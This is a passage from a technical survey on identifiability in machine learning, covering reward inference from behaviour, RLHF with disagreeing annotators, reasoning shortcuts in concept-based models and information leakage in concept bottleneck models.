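But these tasks show only what the planner does with the rewards we tested. A planner could be sensible whenever money is at stake and perverse otherwise. We have to assume that people make similar mistakes when we don't know their rewards, and the tasks with known rewards can't confirm this. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues also met significant practical challenges in 2019 when they learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps.

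Another option is to look at how a decision is made. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone reading the program could tell what Alice wants, but only if variables with names like "probability of winning" mean what their names suggest. For a human brain or a trained network, working out what the internal variables mean is the original problem.

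Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Since observation alone can't justify these judgments, people must already share such assumptions. This offers some hope that a fairly small set would be enough, but nobody has shown how small it could be.

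### When beliefs and preferences can be separated

Economists usually assume that people choose well given their beliefs, which excludes perverse planners but leaves the beliefs unknown. Suppose an agent can do nothing, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble that gives a reward of r if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent believes the gamble succeeds with probability q, a softmax agent with β = 1 has log-odds of gambling equal to qr. If we observe log-odds of 1, the agent might value success at 2 and give it a probability of 0.5, or value it at 10 and give it a probability of 0.1. As in the ab = 6 problem, the observation fixes only the product of the two factors, which here are a belief and a reward.

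*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews the assumptions that economists use to separate values from beliefs. The most common is rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. A researcher can then estimate q from how often the gamble succeeds, and divide by q to find r.

If the assumption is wrong, a mistaken belief looks like a preference. Suppose the gamble succeeds a tenth of the time, but the agent expects it to succeed half the time and values success at 2. The researcher will infer that the agent values success at 10. Some newer methods avoid estimating probabilities by learning directly from recorded transitions. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, because the records show what happened, not what the agent expected.

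If the reward is known, the same division gives the belief. According to Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study professional tennis. They assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form that beliefs could take. They then inferred what servers believed about their chances from the servers' choices of where to serve. The researchers concluded that servers play suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. But if servers don't choose well given their beliefs, the method could mistake a failure to optimise for a false belief. Rawat and Rust note that there is little work on telling these explanations apart.

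An experiment can sometimes identify both factors. Suppose we offer the agent in the example an extra payment worth 1 if the gamble succeeds. The log-odds become q(r + 1), which is 1.5 if q is 0.5 and 1.1 if q is 0.1. The increase equals q, so we can calculate r. This works only if we know what the payment is worth to the agent and the offer doesn't change its beliefs.

Knowing the reward for just one action in each state only partly separates values from beliefs. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. They assumed that stopping has a reward of 0 and ends the sequence. According to Rawat and Rust, this separates the immediate reward of reading an episode from the expected value of later ones. But it doesn't show whether readers' expectations are accurate. If readers wrongly expect a story to improve, the model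 will overstate how much they enjoy the current episode.

Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments in which a model of this kind, estimated on the control group, accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is good evidence that the model's assumptions were close enough to the truth for those predictions. But a perverse pair would have predicted the same changes, so the experiments can't rule one out.

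### Which errors in the behavioural model matter

Every behavioural model of people is somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this with unlimited data. An agent with true reward R produces the policy g(R), but the researcher assumes a different model f and finds a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to the error if R′ is always close to R.

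Skalse and Abate measure how close two rewards are by how similarly they rank policies. They remove the effects of shaping and redistribution, rescale both rewards to the same size, and take half the distance between them. The resulting number is 0 if the rewards put all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite.

The softmax models tolerate any error in the inverse temperature β. If a researcher assumes β = 2 for the two-state agent when it is really 1, the inferred rewards are half their true size, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. More generally, a softmax model tolerates an error exactly when the agent always behaves as the model would predict for a reward close to the true one.

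By contrast, the true reward can still fit the agent's choices when the researcher has the wrong discount factor. Suppose the two-state agent gains 1 for arriving in B and has a discount factor of 0.5, but the researcher believes it is 0.49. The log-odds of choosing B are 1 at either discount factor, so the true reward still fits. Any reward produced from it by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.49 also fits.

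If B has a potential of 200 and A has a potential of 0, shaping adds 0.49 × 200 = 98 for arriving in B and subtracts 200 for each step that starts there. Under the true discount factor of 0.5, the subtraction on the next step is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100 on arrival, so shaping produces a net loss of 2. The true reward for arriving in B is 1, so the inferred reward is equivalent to losing 1 for arriving there. An agent that optimised the inferred reward with the true discount factor would always choose A.

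A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if the potential is larger. Skalse and Abate prove that, for optimal agents and both kinds of softmax agent, no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5, unless actions have no effect on the next state. The same is true of errors in the assumed dynamics, with redistribution in place of shaping. Such errors are realistic because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

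A different account of how people turn values into actions would not solve the problem. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) includes a lemma showing that if an error prevents us from recovering the reward from some intermediate quantity, it also prevents us from recovering it from anything computed from that quantity. For example, if we couldn't recover the reward from an agent's exact advantages because we had the wrong discount factor, we couldn't recover it from choices based on those advantages either.

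Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. An agent that gains 0.001 by choosing B chooses it 50.025% of the time, and one that loses 0.001 chooses it 49.975% of the time. The policies are almost the same, but the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. This example is less worrying than the one about discounting, because either agent loses little by choosing the worse option. The distance measure doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so reversing even a weak preference gives the maximum error.

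These results all describe the worst case, and an algorithm won't necessarily choose such a misleading reward. In the discounting example, the misleading reward includes a penalty of 200 for moving from B to A, and a researcher might reasonably exclude such large numbers. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the problems, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

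### Feedback from people who disagree

Developers of language models often use human feedback to train a reward model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The feedback usually consists of choices between two responses to the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one response equal its reward minus the other's. For a single reward function, these choices identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

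But the feedback comes from many people, who may want different things. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. In another, all six orders are equally common. Every pair splits people 50–50 in both populations, so pairwise choices can't show which population we have. A single reward function fitted to these choices would give all three responses the same score.

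Rankings of all three responses distinguish the populations immediately. In the first, everyone puts Y in the middle, while in the second only a third of people do. A ranking shows which preferences occur together in one person, and separate pairwise choices lose this information. (If the data recorded who made each choice, one person's choices on all three pairs would serve as a ranking.)

In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) credit Qin and colleagues with the general result that pairwise choices do not identify the types of annotator in a mixed population. Identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

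Rankings of three responses at a time are not always enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so describing an arbitrary population takes 23 independent proportions. There are four possible trios, and rankings of each trio provide at most five independent frequencies, or 20 in total. Identifying the population then requires longer rankings or an extra assumption, such as that the population contains only a small number of types.

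### Measuring disagreement with two thresholds

A less ambitious goal is to learn how much people disagree about each response, without identifying who wants what. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that the value of a response varies according to a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is then

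Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Pairwise choices do not determine the means and standard deviations, because the predicted choices stay the same if we add the same number to every mean or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict the same choices as means of 3 and 0 with standard deviations of 3. The Bradley–Terry model removes the ambiguity from multiplication by fixing the amount of noise, but it must then treat disagreement about two responses as a smaller difference in reward.

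Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels for individual responses, called anchor labels. They record whether the value of a response reaches a low threshold τ₁ and whether it reaches a higher threshold τ₂, much like rating it bad, normal or good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of reaching each threshold, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). The normal distribution gives two equations:

r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂.

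Subtracting one from the other gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1 and a response reaches them 84% and 50% of the time, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If another response reaches them 69% and 50% of the time, z₁ is about 0.5, so its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. Pairwise choices between these responses would split evenly and would not show that people disagree more about the second.

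The gap between two thresholds fixes the scale of the means and standard deviations. With only one threshold, even together with pairwise choices, multiplying every standard deviation and every mean's distance from the threshold by the same number would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

The solution depends on the normal distribution and on thresholds that mean the same to everyone. If some people are stricter than others about what counts as good, the difference will look like disagreement about the response. If people fall into two opposed camps, a mean and a standard deviation won't show the split.

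In simulations, where the true values are known, the method recovered both the mean and the variance, while methods that used only preferences did not. Fang and colleagues also tested it on four preference datasets in which annotators or language-model judges often disagreed: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. It consistently modelled rewards better than the other methods they tried. It also consistently improved a language model's responses more, both when they used the reward model for training and when they used it to pick the best of several responses.

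The results on real data are weaker evidence that the method identifies human disagreement. Preference datasets often lack anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues created them by thresholding scores from other reward models or language-model judges at chosen percentiles. The proof requires the probability that a response's value to people reaches each threshold, but a single score only places the response above or below it. The estimated variance may therefore partly reflect how the scores vary among similar responses. The scores also add information about quality from another model, which could improve performance even if the estimated variance were wrong.

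## Concepts learned only from task labels

An agent's behaviour shows only the joint effect of its reward and its planner, so a wrong reward can fit the behaviour if the planner compensates for it. Concept-based models have a similar weakness. In these networks, a concept extractor turns an input, such as a photograph of a street, into values for concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian". An inference layer then turns the concepts into a label, such as "stop". People can follow the reasoning if the concepts mean what their names suggest. But labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so developers often train these models on the final labels alone.

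A common test task uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The input is two images, the concepts are the two digits, and the label is whether their sum is odd. An extractor that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 always gives the correct label. For example, it reads 7 and 2 as 1 and 0, and both pairs have an odd sum. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether the extractor has learned to read digits or only to tell odd from even.

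Concepts learned only from task labels can fail when someone reuses them for another task. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car with a built-in rule to stop for red lights and pedestrians. If the car's concept extractor classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. But if engineers put the same extractor in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians.

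### Intended semantics

Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, define what it would mean for such a model to get its concepts right. Let g be the list of true concepts behind an input, α(g) the concepts that the extractor produces, and β(c) the label that the inference layer gives for the concepts c. The true rule is β\*. The model has the intended semantics if

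α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β\*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

where P reorders the concepts and ψ relabels the values of each concept without merging any of them. For example, a network may read every 3 as 5 and every 5 as 3, as long as its inference layer swaps them back. A model with the intended semantics gives the right label for every combination of concepts, including combinations missing from its training data.

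The extractor's part of this definition matches a level of recovery used in causal representation learning, where the evidence determines the individual variables up to their order and an invertible function of each. The definition also requires the read-out to undo any such reordering or transformation by the extractor.

A reasoning shortcut is a solution that predicts the training labels perfectly but lacks the intended semantics. The extractor, the inference layer, or both may be wrong. If developers supply the rule in advance, the rule already gives each value a meaning, so even relabelling the values is a mistake. In that case, an extractor that swaps 3 and 5 would be a shortcut.

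Whether something is a shortcut also depends on which concepts people have in mind. If they wanted the concepts "even" and "odd", the extractor that reads 7 as 1 would be correct. Bortolotti and colleagues accept any choice of true concepts that fits their assumptions, and point out that a finer set of concepts may allow more shortcuts.

### Counting shortcuts

We can list every shortcut if we use only the digits 0, 1 and 2. Suppose all nine pairs appear in training, and one extractor reads both images and treats all images of the same digit alike. The extractor is then one of the 3³ = 27 maps from {0, 1, 2} to itself.

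Suppose first that the inference layer already contains the parity rule. A map fits all the labels exactly when 0 and 2 get values of the same parity and 1 gets a value of the opposite parity. This can happen in two ways:

- 0 and 2 both get even values. Each can become 0 or 2, and 1 has to stay 1, which gives four maps.
- 0 and 2 both get odd values. Both have to become 1, and 1 can become 0 or 2, which gives two maps.

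Six maps therefore fit. One leaves every digit unchanged, and the other five are shortcuts.

If the network also has to learn the rule, there are many more shortcuts. The rule is a table with nine entries, one for each pair of concept values, and each entry is "odd" or "even". Six extractors give the three digits three different values. Each fits the training labels with exactly one table, which undoes the relabelling, so all six solutions have the intended semantics. Another six extractors merge 0 and 2 and give 1 a different value. They use only two of the three values, so the training labels determine four entries of the table and leave the other five free. Each of these extractors fits the labels with 2⁵ = 32 tables, which makes 6 × 32 = 192 shortcuts.

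The same calculation for larger sets of digits gives these numbers:

| Digits | Shortcuts with a known rule | Shortcuts with a learned rule | Learned rule, ignoring unused table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 5 | 192 | 6 |
| 0 to 3 | 31 | 55,296 | 60 |
| 0 to 4 | 179 | 57,917,440 | 740 |

The large numbers in the third column come mostly from table entries for values that the extractor never produces. Those entries don't affect any prediction, so the last column better measures the number of different solutions. That number still grows faster than the number of shortcuts with a known rule.

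Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with a known rule and about 100,000 with a learned one, both for digits 0 to 4. Their figures actually fit the four digits 0 to 3, with each extractor counted twice. With a known rule, 32 shared extractors fit the labels for those four digits, and doubling that gives 64. They apparently count each extractor twice because they treat an extractor that swaps its two outputs as a separate solution.

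These counts don't measure how likely training is to find the intended solution, because training could favour that one solution over millions of shortcuts, or a single shortcut over all other solutions.

### When labels are enough

Some tasks have no shortcuts. Suppose the label is the sum of the two digits instead of its parity, and every pair appears in training. If the extractor gave 3 and 5 the same value, the inference layer would receive the same input for (3, 3) and (5, 5), but it would have to output 6 for the first and 10 for the second. So every digit must have its own value, and the labels then determine the whole table. If the rule is known, the pair (g, g) gives α(g) + α(g) = 2g, so α(g) = g.

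This proof relies on pairs of equal digits. If every training pair combined a digit from 0 to 4 with a digit from 5 to 9, an extractor could add 1 to every small digit and subtract 1 from every large one without changing any sum.

These examples use deterministic extractors, which give each true digit one definite value. Real extractors output probabilities, such as a 60% chance of 3 and a 40% chance of 5. The main theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues covers these too. It applies to a task with no deterministic shortcuts and shows that every model with the highest possible likelihood then has the intended semantics. The theorem has three further assumptions:

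1. The input determines the true concepts. (The latest version of the paper calls this extrapolability, and an earlier one called it invertibility.) A scrawl that could be either a 1 or a 7 would violate it.
2. The true concepts determine the label, with no randomness. The result about recovering latent variables from softmax probabilities needed the opposite.
3. The inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality. If two combinations of concepts lead to different labels, then spreading probability over both must make the layer less confident in its top label than it would be for the better of the two.

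Extremality stops an optimal model from hedging between concepts that imply different labels, because the model has to give the correct label a probability of 1 and hedging would lower that probability. An inference layer that rounded its inputs, treating a 60% chance of 3 as a certain 3, would violate extremality. It could still give the correct label a probability of 1 when the extractor hedged, so the labels couldn't determine the extractor's probabilities. Bortolotti and colleagues show that several popular designs satisfy extremality.

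Hedging between values that imply the same labels is impossible for a different reason. Suppose an extractor hedges between two values for the digit 3 that both fit the labels. Always choosing the first value would then fit the labels, and so would always choosing the second. But under the intended semantics, the other nine digits take up nine of the ten values, which leaves only one for the digit 3. One of the two choices would therefore be a deterministic shortcut, and the theorem assumes that there are none.

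Conversely, if a task with a known rule has two deterministic solutions, models that use probabilistic logic can have infinitely many others that mix the two. Marconato and colleagues also show that when labels are partly random, which violates the second assumption, the best-fitting solutions may include mixtures that don't come from combining deterministic solutions. Sometimes all the best-fitting solutions are of this kind, so counting deterministic shortcuts would reveal little.

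The theorem is hard to apply to a new problem because counting the shortcuts requires knowing the true concepts, the true rule and which combinations occur in training. Someone who wants a network to discover the rule doesn't have all of this.

### What trained networks learn

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six kinds of model on labels alone, using the same extractor for both digits. They gave the correct rule in advance only to DeepProbLog, which reasons with probabilistic logic. After training, they found the best match between each model's concept values and the true digits, then calculated F1 scores. These scores combine precision and recall and equal 1 when every prediction is correct.

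| Model | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (given the rule) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Concept bottleneck network | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning (fuzzy logic) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning (probabilistic logic) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
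| Ensemble of extractors | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

On digit addition, which has no shortcuts, most models learned both the labels and the digits well. The ensemble did worse on the labels, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to a design that gives up some accuracy for better-calibrated confidence. The theorem doesn't cover the self-explaining network because that network's inference layer changes from one input to the next.

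On parity, every model predicted the labels well and none learned the digits. The average F1 score of 0.07 is what we would expect from a network that only tells odd from even. Such a network has one value for the five even digits and another for the five odd digits, and we can match each value to only one digit. Each matched digit has a recall of 1, a precision of about 1/5 and an F1 score of about 1/3. The other eight digits score 0, so the average over all ten is about 0.07. Bortolotti and colleagues also measured the share of the ten values that a network never uses. This share was 0.80 for both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning, which means each used two values.

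These networks found the simplest solution that fit, a tendency the paper calls simplicity bias. DeepProbLog did better but still left about a third of the values unused, so having the rule wasn't enough to make it use them all.

The results were similar on Clevr, a set of computer-drawn scenes in which each object has a shape, colour, material and size. The labels came from logical rules, such as whether a scene contains both a large cube and a large cylinder. Three models scored 0.99 on the labels and between 0.19 and 0.25 on the concepts. Two of them had to learn the rule, and their inference layers scored only 0.01 when given the true concepts.

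A third test used photographs from the driving dataset BDD-OIA, with 21 concepts. DeepProbLog scored 0.69 on the labels and 0.44 on the concepts, and the concept bottleneck network scored 0.62 and 0.43. These scores are weaker evidence of shortcuts, because neither model predicted the labels well. Their concepts may be poor simply because training was far from the optimum.

Even on digit addition, good label predictions didn't guarantee good concepts. The concept bottleneck network in the table was trained with a small extra term encouraging it to use all the concept values. Without that term, its label score stayed at 0.98, but its concept score fell from 0.99 to 0.74. Its average negative log-likelihood also rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so it was further from the optimum the theorem assumes.

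### Combinations missing from training

When training data leaves out some combinations of concepts, a model can learn a shortcut that fails on those combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck network to predict the parity of the sum of two digits, but left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. One shortcut is to read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, so it is correct for every training pair. For the missing pairs it gives −1, which isn't a valid label.

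The researchers then tested the network on the missing pairs. They tried adding two kinds of training data: concept labels, which give the true digits in an image, and rule examples, which give the inference layer true digits with the correct parity.

| Extra training data | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule examples | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
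| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, so the network had learned a definite but wrong rule for the missing pairs. Concept labels helped it read the digits, but they provide no evidence about the parity of an even digit followed by an odd one. Those pairs make up 25 of the 100 entries in the rule's table.

The failure of rule examples alone is more surprising. The true parity rule gives the same answer when the digits are swapped, and the same extractor reads both digits, so a network that applied this rule and classified odd–even pairs correctly would also classify even–odd pairs correctly. The examples therefore can't have taught the network to apply the full parity rule to its own concepts.

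Even the network with both kinds of extra data did not fully learn the intended semantics. When the researchers tested its inference layer separately on the missing pairs, it scored 0.69 on average, and scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.27).

### Remedies that remove shortcuts

According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of deterministic shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective and the design of the extractor. Changing any of these can remove some shortcuts.

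The easiest remedy is to process each object separately. In the example with the digits 0, 1 and 2, an extractor that reads both images together can assign any pair of values to any pair of digits. When the rule is known, the extractor fits the labels if it maps each pair to one whose sum has the same parity. Five of the nine pairs have an even sum and four have an odd sum, so 5⁵ × 4⁴ = 800,000 extractors fit the labels. Using the same extractor for each image reduces this number to six. For photographs, developers can first use another network to find the objects and then process them one at a time.

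Training on several tasks that share concepts also helps. Suppose the same extractor must also predict whether the product of the two digits is 0. It must then read 0 as 0 and both 1 and 2 as non-zero, which four extractors do. Six extractors fit the parity task, and the only one that fits both tasks reads every digit correctly. In general, a model that is optimal on several tasks is also optimal on a single task that combines their rules. However, it is difficult to find enough different tasks that use the same concepts.

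A few concept labels can be just as effective. If the parity rule is known and we label one image of a 0 and one image of a 2, the extractor must read these two digits correctly. To fit the parity labels, it must then read 1 correctly too. But this assumes that the extractor treats every image of a 2 like the labelled one. A real network could memorise the labelled image and keep using the shortcut for the rest.

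### Remedies that did little

Developers often prefer remedies that need no extra labels. One is to add a decoder that must reconstruct the input, which discourages the extractor from giving different digits the same concept. Another is entropy maximisation, which encourages the network to use all its concept values equally often. A third is contrastive learning, which trains the network to assign similar concepts to altered copies of the same image and different concepts to different images.

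Bortolotti and colleagues added these methods to the concept bottleneck network on the parity task. None of them improved the concept or rule scores, even in combination, although contrastive learning did make the network use more of its concept values. Rule examples didn't help either, but concept labels improved every measure. The results on Clevr were similar.

In theory, reconstruction should have helped. In the example with a known parity rule, requiring every digit to have a different value leaves only two of the six extractors, the correct one and one that swaps 0 and 2. With a learned rule, all the remaining extractors have the intended semantics. But reconstruction only helps in this way if the concepts contain the information that distinguishes the digits. In the experiments, the decoder also received separate variables meant for handwriting style, and a network could store the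 digit's identity there.

Using more concept values doesn't solve the problem either. A network could use five values for odd digits and five for even digits, and choose among each five by the slant of the handwriting. It would then use all ten values, but none would correspond to a particular digit. This could explain why contrastive learning increased the number of values used without improving the concepts.

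### One labelled example per concept

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, combine a known rule with a single labelled image of each concept. Their method, Soft-PNet, has three main steps:

1. The method makes altered copies of each labelled image, turns them into vectors and averages the vectors to get a prototype for the concept. It then estimates which concept a new image shows from its distance to each prototype.
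2. For each training example, the method finds combinations of concepts that the rule allows. If two digits add up to 10, these are (1, 9), (2, 8) and so on up to (9, 1).
3. The method gives the most weight to combinations that match the prototypes well, and trains the network to predict them.

The labels exclude combinations that break the rule, and the prototypes help choose among the rest. The first test used a version of digit addition in which both digits in each training pair were even or both were odd, while the test pairs mixed the two. An earlier method that searched the allowed combinations without any labelled images read 27% of the digits correctly, and Soft-PNet read 96%. On 4 × 4 Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits and labelled only as valid or invalid, accuracy on the digits rose from 32% to 99%. These labels can't determine which digit is which, because swapping all the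 1s and 2s on a valid board produces another valid board.

Much of this improvement comes from having labelled images at all. A method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), which also uses one labelled image per concept, classified 85% of the digits correctly on the addition task and 99% on Sudoku. Soft-PNet's main advantage is that developers don't have to design a new training objective for each task. Its results on the addition task also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points instead of 17.

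Galván-López and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on the Sudoku task. Without the prototypes, accuracy on the digits fell from 99% to 90%, and the F1 score for whole boards fell from 0.88 to 0.32. They describe this as the most damaging change, but in their own results the scores fell further, to 73% and 0.03, when the method kept only one allowed combination per example. Removing the step that looks for new combinations during training made almost no difference.

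Soft-PNet needs the correct rule to find the allowed combinations, so it doesn't help a network that must also learn the rule. For that case, Bortolotti and colleagues cite a proof by Goyal and colleagues that a variant of the concept bottleneck network can recover concepts with the intended meanings from labels if training includes a penalty that favours sparsity.

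## Concepts learned from annotations

If a few labelled images can remove many shortcuts, labelling every concept in every training image should remove more. An extractor that fits these labels can't swap 3 and 5 or merge all the even digits. But an annotation is usually a yes or a no, and a unit's activation is a real number, so the activation can also encode other information.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gives a simple method for using such annotations. One layer of the network has a unit for each concept, and everything after that layer takes only those units as input. A person can then correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. For example, a radiologist who notices that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can set "bone spur" to absent.

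Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits the extractor to the annotations and the inference layer to the true concepts. The inference layer receives the extractor's predictions only at test time.
- Sequential training fits the extractor in the same way, then fits the inference layer to the extractor's predictions.
- Joint training fits both parts at once, minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

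For yes-or-no concepts, the sequential and joint versions pass on the extractor's raw scores, called logits, which a sigmoid function would turn into probabilities.

They tested the models on two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten graded clinical concepts and an arthritis grade as the label. The second has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. Results for the x-rays are root mean square errors.

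| Training | Arthritis grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network (concepts from a linear probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Koh and colleagues took the low concept errors as a sign that the models' concepts matched the true ones. The bird annotations are a weak basis for that conclusion. Because the original annotations were noisy, they replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". An extractor could therefore fit the training labels by recognising the species and assigning its attributes, without using the wing's appearance in the photograph. These data matter because many researchers use them. In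 *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found the bird photographs in 72 of the 123 papers on concept bottlenecks they surveyed.

### What an activation of 0.91 can carry

Suppose a network's "has wings" unit has an activation of 0.91 for every sparrow and 0.99 for every gull. Both values are above 0.5, so both count as "has wings", and the concept accuracy is perfect. But the next layer receives the activations themselves, so it can classify everything above 0.95 as a gull. The unit's activation then distinguishes the two birds even though both have wings, and this extra information is called leakage.

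If the evidence is that the thresholded activations match the annotations, the thresholded concept is identifiable on the annotated inputs. The exact activation values are not identifiable, because any values above 0.5 for winged animals and below 0.5 for other animals would match equally well.

The concept loss pushes both activations towards 1, but only weakly. For a winged bird the loss is −ln(activation), which is 0.094 at 0.91 and 0.010 at 0.99. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the birds, so in joint training an activation of 0.91 instead of 0.99 would add only about 0.0008 to the total loss for each sparrow picture. Telling the two species apart would reduce the label loss by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the next layer receives logits, the push is weaker still. Logits of 10 and 15 both have a concept loss below 0.0001, and the next layer can easily distinguish them.

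Even a perfectly calibrated extractor can leak information about the class. If sparrows often sit with their wings hidden, the correct probability of "has wings" given the picture may be lower for sparrows.

### The experiments of 2021

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained x-ray models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared each one with a predictor that received the concept's true value. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 for this predictor, 0.79 for the independent model, 0.75 for the sequential model and 0.44 for the joint model. The joint model's error with all ten concepts was 0.42, so the single unit had already carried nearly everything the other nine could add.

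Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both the independent and joint models. We would expect this if the extractor had learned to recognise species, although they also suspect that the saliency methods may be unsuited to the task.

They concluded that independent training might be the only scheme that meets the aims of a concept bottleneck. Joint training already clearly encouraged leakage, since the label loss rewards it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs when the extractor is trained without the labels. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained an extractor on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so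 they contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. An inference layer trained on the extractor's probabilities still classified 69% of the digits correctly as odd or even, compared with 50% for guessing.

The probabilities depend on how far an image lies from the extractor's boundary for a concept. An image that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability than one that looks nothing like a 4. The two activations therefore preserved much of the layout of the data, including its main direction of variation, which alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. Concepts defined by random planes through the input space also leaked information, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts.

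Another experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The label was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had units only for the signs of the first two. Those signs determine the label if they agree, but otherwise it depends on the third number. A model that uses only the true signs of the first two numbers can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third number.

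Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not stop the leakage, and the unit did not reliably represent that concept. Removing correlations between units did not stop the leakage either, since uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage can occur without lowering concept or label accuracy, so researchers have designed separate measures for it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the true concepts from the model's accuracy. In the digit experiment, this gives 69% − 50% = 19 percentage points. The measure misses leakage that only compensates for badly predicted concepts.

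A measure for individual concepts, from Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), uses mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For a true concept c, its activation ĉ and a label y, the leakage is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. With only sparrows and gulls, "has wings" reveals 0 bits about the species, the activation reveals 1 bit, and the species has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the leakage is 1. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, reports the average of this score over all concepts.

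Subtracting two totals can hide leakage if the activation loses some information about the concept and gains as much about something else. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids this by measuring I(y; ĉ | c), the information about the label that the activations add once the concepts are known. Scoring concepts one at a time can also miss leakage, because two activations can each reveal nothing about the label but determine it together, as two coin tosses determine whether the coins match.

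### Adding the missing bottleneck

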